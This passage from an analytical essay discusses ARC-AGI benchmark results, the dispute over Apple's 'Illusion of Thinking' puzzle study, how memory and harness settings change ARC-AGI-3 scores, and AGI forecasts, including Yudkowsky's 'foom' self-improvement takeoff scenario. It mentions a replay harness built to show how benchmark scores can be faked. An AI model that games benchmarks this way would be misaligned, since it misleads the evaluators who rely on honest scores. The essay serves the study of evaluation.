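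Chollet's 2019 claim about a wide range of tasks was too strong, at least for the first models that passed. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also require a player to work out unfamiliar rules. Someone with the skill-stack view would expect this gap and would say that the model had learned to solve grid puzzles but not yet to explore games. On that view, the early failures showed only that one skill was missing. ConceptARC came closest to stating this reading in advance, because it warned that solving individual puzzles need not show a grasp of the concepts behind them.

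But the model must have learned a fairly general skill, something like inferring a rule from a few pictures, because each hidden puzzle has its own rule. The strict version of the skill-stack view would also be harder to defend if a model trained on no ARC-like puzzles did nearly as well as one trained on them.

On the tool-extended view, the 2024 scores were low partly because the models were tested alone. The best evidence is Greenblatt's result, since he raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% without changing the model. The Decoder also credited the high scores on both versions largely to the software around the models. A strict believer in general search could answer that Greenblatt deserves some of the credit, because he supplied the strategy of writing programs and checking them.

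That answer is weaker once a model uses the strategy without help. In December 2025 ARC Prize expected improvements like Poetiq's to move from outside harnesses into the commercial systems. Within a year companies were selling models that scored above 90%. If those models guess, test and revise in their own reasoning, a method that looked like a tool in 2024 is now one of the models' own abilities.

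## Whether a breakdown on long puzzles shows that a model cannot reason

In June 2025, six months after o3's success on ARC-AGI-1, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles that a beginning programmer can write code to solve. It concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". Critics replied within days that the experiment was at fault. Other researchers soon repeated the tests, which gave both sides more data to argue about.

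### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Apple team used puzzles because they could make them harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** make equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. Checkers can only slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour.
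- **River Crossing:** get several actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

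On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium-sized ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Size alone didn't explain the failures. Claude with reasoning almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

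The team then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, stressed this result to the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks. Marcus quotes him in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* as saying that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

This result is less striking for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Checker Jumping algorithm was to try each possible move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to do all the searching. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm does give the moves. But it is a standard textbook example that the models probably already knew, so the result suggests that they had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it.

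### When failure is evidence of a missing ability

Psychologists have long had to interpret the failures of infants and animals. Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), recommends interpreting machines' failures the same way. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping may only reflect poor motor control. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words but never the grammar, which was much better evidence about chimpanzees and language than their failure to speak.

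Failure is good evidence of missing competence if it persists after testers have allowed for other possible causes. To do this, Firestone suggests giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. Most of the replies to the Apple paper name another possible cause, so one can check whether the failure persisted when someone removed that cause.

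One reply was that people fail too. Marcus conceded that many people make mistakes with eight discs, but answered that we invented computers to be more reliable than people, and that AGI should be too. That is a reasonable demand of a product, but failing to meet it doesn't show that a model can't reason, since by the same standard many people can't either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A fair comparison would also have people write out the moves without touching any discs, which is much harder than solving the puzzle by moving them.

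### Whether the models ran out of room

To move *n* discs, one has to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a total of 2^*n* − 1. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that writing down a move takes about 10 tokens. Compared with the limit of 64,000, that gives:

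| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismisses Lawsen's comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, as "an error-ridden joke". Lawsen later corrected the token calculation, and the corrected version correctly shows that no model could have listed the moves for 15 discs within the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all towers of more than 12 discs from their revised paper.

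But the models were already failing at eight discs, where they had room to write the full list of moves 25 times. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This would explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves. Lack of room therefore explains the failures at 13 discs or more, but not those at eight.

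Occasional slips are a better explanation. They can make accuracy collapse on long puzzles, just as they can on long multiplication. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, which take 255 moves. If it had the same chance of getting each move right, that chance was about 99.3%. At that rate it would solve 43% of seven-disc puzzles, 3% of nine-disc puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disc puzzles.

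Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation. Models normally choose each token with some randomness, so the team made R1 always choose the most probable one. It then failed at eight discs every time, so random choice was not the main source of its errors. The error rate also wasn't constant. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve, so some positions seem to have been harder than others.

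### Puzzles with no solution

The River Crossing results had a more embarrassing problem, because the original paper counted failures on impossible puzzles against the models. The main text gave the boat a capacity of three, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. Readers of *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique by Lawrence Chan of METR, an evaluation organisation, noticed that an appendix could be read as allowing a larger boat. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They reply that their conclusion stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

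In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, and ran each one ten times. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs, and it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

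The 100-pair puzzle can be solved in 197 crossings with almost no planning. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back for the next, and so on, so no actor is ever apart from their own agent. Gemini's success is therefore mainly evidence that a model can follow a simple pattern for a long time without a mistake. But its results with the smaller boat suggest that failing at three pairs was a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

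### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This gives the models another way to demonstrate their ability, as sign language did for the chimpanzee Nim.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software to do an integral hasn't shown that they understand calculus. Marcus makes the same comparison and adds that success with code is a "huge win" for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic programs. They are right that a memorised program is weak evidence of reasoning. But the same objection applies to the original test, since someone could also list the moves by following a memorised method.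 If the puzzle is too familiar for success to show that a model can reason, it is also a strange choice for showing that a model can't.

A less familiar puzzle would be more informative. Testers could start the discs in a random legal arrangement and forbid moves directly between the first and third pegs. The puzzle would still be solvable, but the textbook program would no longer solve it. A model that wrote a correct program for this version would have had to work out at least part of the solution itself.

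### Shorter steps and better bookkeeping

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the models could reason but lost track of the discs over a long answer. They had Gemini produce a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position it had reached, and it still failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth without breaking a rule.

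Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and let software keep track of the position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 made one move at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and showed them the result of each move. The models failed on smaller towers than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, mostly because they kept returning to earlier positions. The researchers used the models without extended reasoning and ran each test only once. Even so, these two experiments are the best support for Apple's conclusion, because they removed a plausible obstacle and the models still failed.

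Later work found a way of splitting up the task that does help. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a winning strategy and asked for one move per call, showing only the current position. Su and colleagues had left the whole history of moves in the prompt, and neither earlier study had supplied a strategy. A similar system by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, which also took votes among repeated answers, completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

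Voting worked much less well for Checker Jumping, because the models kept making the same mistakes in a few positions. o4-mini usually chose the right move but then copied out the new row incorrectly, omitting one red checker from a long run. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé got past these positions by asking the model to predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then combining the answers.

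With this help, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested in 2025 were failing with four a side, which takes 24 moves. But the method uses a huge number of tokens, about 43 million for each of the largest puzzles, or roughly 135,000 per move. GPT-5.2 was running at a low reasoning setting, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

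Dropping one letter from a row of identical letters looks like what Firestone would call a performance constraint. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors. If it did, the failures would mostly show that models are bad at copying long runs of the same symbol. But the 2026 results don't show that GPT-5.2 could have found the strategy, because the researchers supplied it, along with the software that divided up the work and counted the votes.

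### What each side counted as reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model on its own can explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps, so they excluded tools. Their interest in "generalizable" reasoning puts them close to the general-search view. Lawsen seems to share much of that view but treats finding the method as the reasoning, and wants tests that can distinguish "reasoning from typing". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether carrying out a known procedure is part of reasoning. If it is, the models of 2025 reasoned unreliably over long stretches. Otherwise, the Tower of Hanoi was a poor test of their reasoning, because they already knew how to solve it.

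The skill-stack view fits the detailed errors better than either position. Knowing a strategy, choosing the next move and copying out a row of checkers look like separate skills, and o4-mini was good at choosing moves but bad at copying rows. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that models do worse at River Crossing than at the Tower of Hanoi because the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. If so, competence depends on practice with each kind of puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with a single barrier to reasoning.

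On the tool-extended view, banning programs ruled out the most sensible way to solve the puzzle. But some failures count against the models even on this view, because the models that went in circles had software to keep track of the discs and used it badly. Marcus wants AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, so he is also setting a standard for the whole system. He just gives the language model little credit for what the code does.

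Chan, whose critique The Decoder summarises, rejects the choice between real thinking and rote memorisation, arguing that both people and machines mostly reason somewhere in between. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying he cares only whether LLMs have useful applications today, not whether they are the "road to AGI".

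## Whether memory and software count as part of the system tested

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small games invented for the test rather than textbook puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover both the goal and the rules. The best models scored below 1% at launch, and in November one scored 100%. Models improved a great deal in those eight months, but the highest scores also depend on letting a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize and OpenAI have disagreed about whether a test should allow that.

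### How the games and the scoring work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen, but nobody tells the player that the pattern is a target. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

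The ARC Prize Foundation divides the 135 games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for its contest. It deliberately made the public games easier, and they have little in common with the other two sets, so a score on the public games can't be compared directly with a score on the semi-private ones.

The scores measure efficiency as well as success. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. For each level it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took, and the middle person's total becomes the baseline, *h*. A model that takes *a* actions gets this score for the level:

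(*h* / *a*)²

Thinking and running code don't count as actions. A player who beats the baseline gets a small bonus, because the ratio can rise to 1.15 before squaring. Later levels count more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Suppose a model plays an invented game with five levels and gets stuck on the fourth:

| Level | Baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
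|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The total is 1.77 out of a possible 15, so the model scores 11.8% for the game. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels it completed, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. Official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, at which point finishing that level would earn only 4%.

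ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with the grid puzzles, the 100% isn't a typical person's score. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, and many who finished took more actions than the median person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

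The models' scores were still very low. On the semi-private games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%, so these models seldom matched the baseline on even the first level.

### Three kinds of mistake

Because ARC Prize records every move, it could look for the causes of low scores. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

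The most common mistake was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. In another game, it correctly described a mirror effect but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong instead of acting on that observation.

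The third mistake was to complete a level without understanding why the solution worked. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The game was actually about matching and pushing shapes. Opus's wrong theory was good enough for the first level but failed on the second, where Opus kept clicking on targets to try to fill them.

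ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled on wrong theories while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. People who hold the general-search view would consider these failures much more serious than a slip on the two-hundredth move of the Tower of Hanoi, because finding the rules of a new game is close to what they mean by intelligence. But a player who couldn't remember what it was thinking a moment ago would also keep starting again with new theories, as GPT-5.5 did. Memory loss explains Opus's trouble in ka59 less well, because there it held on to the wrong idea too firmly.

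### Why ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness

The harness in these tests was deliberately simple. The model was told that it was playing a game and should win, then shown the grid and asked for an action. It had no tools, but whatever it wrote in its reply stayed available on the next turn.

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who prepared it for the test. To show how misleading a harness could be, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. Less blatant help, such as strategy advice or tools suited to these games, can also raise scores. The Foundation compared its approach to testing a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time, and argued that future AGI systems won't need "task-specific external handholding".

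The Foundation also tested harnesses on the full set of public games, after researchers had built them with access to only three of those games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The Foundation concluded from this that the models could read the grids and send their moves correctly, since otherwise the same model couldn't have scored 97.1% with any harness. This is a useful check, although it comes from one game. The Foundation also concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to new games. The example supports this less well, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers were working with. The harness apparently helped a great deal with at least one game it wasn't designed for, and not at all with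 another.

The 97.1% may not have come from the researchers' knowledge of the games. The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so the model gained a better memory and the ability to run programs at the same time. A result like this can't show which of them mattered.

### OpenAI changes two settings

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff reviewed the model's attempts and found two features of the harness that were causing it to lose earlier information.

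After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid takes 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so at most about 42 grids would fit. People take around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of a game called vc33. If a model took as many, the harness would drop the start of the level before the model finished it.

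OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to work out the whole game each time.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, and it didn't publish separate scores for the two settings. It also used the public games, which could have been in its model's training data. But both conditions used the same model and games, so familiarity with the games can't easily explain the difference.

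The experiment shows that memory made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show that the model was better than Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had just reported a record 30.2% for Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with that figure, although ARC Prize's official scores come from the harder, hidden games.

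François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he thought it fair to use general settings available to any customer, but rejected harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

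### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested the effect of memory itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features for keeping private reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize tried both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

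| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These results are better evidence than OpenAI's experiment, because the games were hidden and the organisation that designed the test ran both conditions. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness.

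Retained reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the bottom row. A model set to do no reasoning should have little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the benefit presumably came from keeping a better record of earlier moves and replies. With the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately reasons more in its replies, which the harness keeps.

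Astra's visible notes were often very good. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand it had made up for lengthening and shortening coloured parts of a mechanism. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When ARC Prize reported this result, it said it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could complete the games.

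People are still much cheaper. The best run with the adapter cost an average of about $342 per game across the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model's 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison, and points out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

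That correction is right, but TNW's headline goes too far the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's experiment, and it scored only 38.3% on easier games. Astra got almost everything right on harder games with much the same help. So the model had improved greatly regardless of the harness, and the adapter revealed more of that improvement.

### Memory, code and human knowledge

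People on both sides of this dispute use the word "harness" for very different kinds of help. It is useful to separate three of them:

| Kind of help | Example | What a high score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Retained memory | OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old moves | The model can learn a game when it can build on its own earlier thinking |
| Freedom to write and run code | The model writes a program that searches for a route | The model can build and use tools, if it wrote them itself |
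| Human knowledge of the games | Engineers tell the software which shapes are likely to be buttons | Mostly that the engineers understood the games |

As far as outsiders can tell, the adapter gives only the first kind. It contains no information about the games' levels or buttons, and any developer can turn on the same features for unrelated work. But ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning that OpenAI keeps, and it has always accepted that a company's model might be using hidden tools.

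ARC Prize separately tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote others to handle fights and predict where the patrols would go, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes PRO-LONG's results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers could not run programs. That is fair, but the credit for the maze solver belongs mostly to the model because Astra wrote it itself.

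Contestants in the 2026 ARC Prize also combined memory with code. Frieder used an agent that tried a few moves at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and reusable programs. The agent did not train on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games despite its name. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and co-authors won the contest's prize for best paper. According to Faisal, their method keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code.

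The third kind of help is less useful than one might expect. Tufa Labs, which won an early prize in the contest, let a fairly small model run Python and found that tools the team had made by hand lowered its scores. The second-placed entry did include human advice, as rules that made exploratory clicks favour small shapes in rare colours. The third-placed entrant had built components to propose several moves and choose between them, but did best with all of them switched off. ARC Prize also reports that this entrant found the public games a poor guide to leaderboard scores, so tuning a system on those games may be a waste of time.

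A harness can mix all three kinds. TNW reports that with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level. One can't tell how much of this improvement would carry over to new games without knowing which games the model played and whether anyone at Nvidia had studied them first.

### Which test is fair

The best argument for the standard harness is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions. If each company chose its own harness, a difference in scores might come from the model or from the software, and only the company would know which. The standard harness also reveals a weakness that the adapter hides. With the standard harness, a model has to decide what will matter later and write it down, as if handing an unfinished job to a colleague. Astra was only moderately good at this, which its 99.9% score doesn't show.

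OpenAI's best argument is that the standard harness removes something its models are trained to rely on. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a model can build on its earlier reasoning, so it has had little need to repeat everything important in its visible replies. Testing it without that reasoning measures how well it performs when it loses information it would normally keep. As OpenAI puts it, such tests "rarely measure models in isolation", because somebody always has to decide what the model sees.

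I think OpenAI is right about the comparison with people. ARC Prize's testers had no notebooks, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter puts a model in a similar position. Under the standard harness, the model is more like Otto, the man in Clark and Chalmers's example who can use only what he has written in his notebook. If a person played badly with Otto's limitation, few people would conclude that they couldn't learn new games.

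Even so, Astra may have beaten the average person when it ran without the adapter. It scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, while OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier.

The case for the standard harness is stronger when comparing companies, but the harness isn't completely neutral. It favours models that put more of their thinking into their replies. Its critics also suspected that, in July, ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface without the memory features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, models were getting different amounts of help under the same rules.

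### What the gap between the scores would show

ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them, because in its view the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same simple conditions, while the adapter shows how well each model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. In April, the Foundation planned to allow no such additions on its official leaderboard. The change seems right, because reporting both scores keeps all the information the standard scores provide.

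ARC Prize lists the best scores of late 2026 on its results page, and Faisal adds the standard-harness scores that the organisers announced on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Best score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

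The best scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from their providers' adapters. The results page doesn't name the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it is presumably Anthropic's adapter, since the standard score is much lower.

The best scores have almost no room left to rise, so the gap can narrow further only if the standard scores rise. OpenAI's gap narrowed by 7.5 points this way between September and November. The natural explanation is that the newer model keeps better notes, but OpenAI may also have trained it on games of this kind under similar conditions, since ARC Prize publishes its testing code. One could distinguish these explanations by giving both models a long task unrelated to games, deleting their private reasoning at intervals, and seeing whether the newer one loses less.

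If the gap persisted, someone who holds the skill-stack view would say that note-keeping is a skill developers hadn't trained much. Someone who holds the tool-extended view would treat the adapter score as the real one and the gap as the result of removing part of the system. Someone who holds the general-search view and thinks these models have general intelligence would find the gap harder to explain, because a good general learner ought to notice that it keeps forgetting things and start writing more down.

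But the model may not have had enough information to notice. The instructions that the Foundation published in April include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," but no warning that everything else will disappear. ARC Prize could add one sentence explaining this and run the standard test again. If the scores rose close to those with the adapter, the models could already keep good notes and had only lacked the warning that they needed to. If the scores hardly changed, the weakness would be more serious and would probably affect other tasks that a model has to stop and resume.

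Some models still do badly at ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed, although Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. The benchmark can still distinguish among smaller models and systems that run on modest hardware, but it can measure little further progress by the best systems.

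ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI. It points out that every game has fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do. TNW quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its position has not changed.

Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will concentrate on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Human knowledge in the harness would be a bigger problem there than in the games, where telling a model which shapes are probably buttons saves it some exploring. If an engineer suggests a promising idea for an invention task, the engineer may have done the work that the test is supposed to measure.

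## What each view predicts about progress and how the predictions have fared

Proponents of any of the three views can explain the ARC scores in hindsight. Working out what each view predicts and then checking it against what happened is riskier and more informative.

### What to expect from each view

The skill-stack view predicts uneven progress. Developers add skills piece by piece, so a model can become excellent at algebra without getting better at writing business letters. The general-search view allows for years of disappointment, because a system can accumulate tricks without having the general ability. Once it has that ability, though, it should improve at many tasks at about the same time, including some that nobody trained it for. The tool-extended view predicts large gains from giving the same model a better memory, better tools or colleagues who check its work.

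| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-stack | Training in one subject leaves unrelated subjects unchanged | Large gains in many subjects that developers did not train for |
| General-search | A model that succeeds at hard new problems soon learns ordinary jobs too | A model makes discoveries in one field but stays bad for years at work that a new employee picks up in a month |
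| Tool-extended | The same model does much better with memory, tools or a team | Good tools make little difference, and nearly all gains come from better models |

"Uneven progress" is a weak prediction, since hardly anyone expects progress to be even. The skill-stack view makes a strong prediction only if its supporters say which skills will lag, such as those for which developers have little training data. Supporters of the general-search view need to set a time limit for the broad gains they expect, because otherwise they can always say the gains are about to arrive.

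### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The clearest early disagreement was between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in a series of blog posts in late 2008 about what would happen when AI became good at improving AI. The book that collects their posts is more than 700 pages long and includes a debate they held in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". A single project's AI would become much more capable within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and leave everyone else behind. He thought an AI that was good enough at designing AI would improve itself, and each improved version would be better at making the next improvement. He also pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of other apes, yet only people build rockets. This suggested to him that a small change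 in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

Hanson expected many people to make separate improvements and build on each other's work. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the Industrial Revolution, in which mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then to railways. During the debate Hanson defended Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common sense, because he thought a mind's power comes mostly from knowing a great many things. He thought change could still be fast, and had argued in 1998 that software copies of human brains might make the world economy double every few months. But he expected the growth to spread across the economy instead of staying inside one laboratory.

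Hanson's position is close to the skill-stack view and Yudkowsky's to the general-search view. But the speed of self-improvement also depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which neither view settles. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each one doubles the speed of research. If every improvement is equally hard, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of them fit into two years. If each is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year, so improvements never come any faster. Someone could believe in a single general ability and still expect this slower outcome.

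### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Chollet, LeCun and Hassabis have made forecasts in interviews and on conference panels. They don't mean the same thing by AGI, so the dates they give for it are only loosely comparable.

| Who, when and where | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years | Hard to test, but Chollet has since become more optimistic |
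| LeCun, January 2025, Davos | Within about five years, nobody sensible would use LLMs of the current kind as the central part of an AI system | Not due until 2030, but LLMs are still central |
| Hassabis, March 2025, a briefing in London | AGI in five to ten years | Not due |
| LeCun, March 2025, the Big Technology podcast | LLMs would seem like having someone with a PhD beside you, but would not invent solutions to new problems | Wrong about mathematics |
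| Chollet, 2025, a second interview with Patel | AGI in about five years, where he would earlier have said ten | Not due |
| Hassabis, January 2026, Davos | A 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade; mathematics and coding easier to automate than natural science, partly because one can verify the output | First part not due; second part fits so far |

Chollet changed his mind the most. After o3's success on ARC-AGI-1, he halved his estimate of the time left until AGI. This follows from his theory, since someone who thinks intelligence is one ability should change their mind a lot after a single good test.

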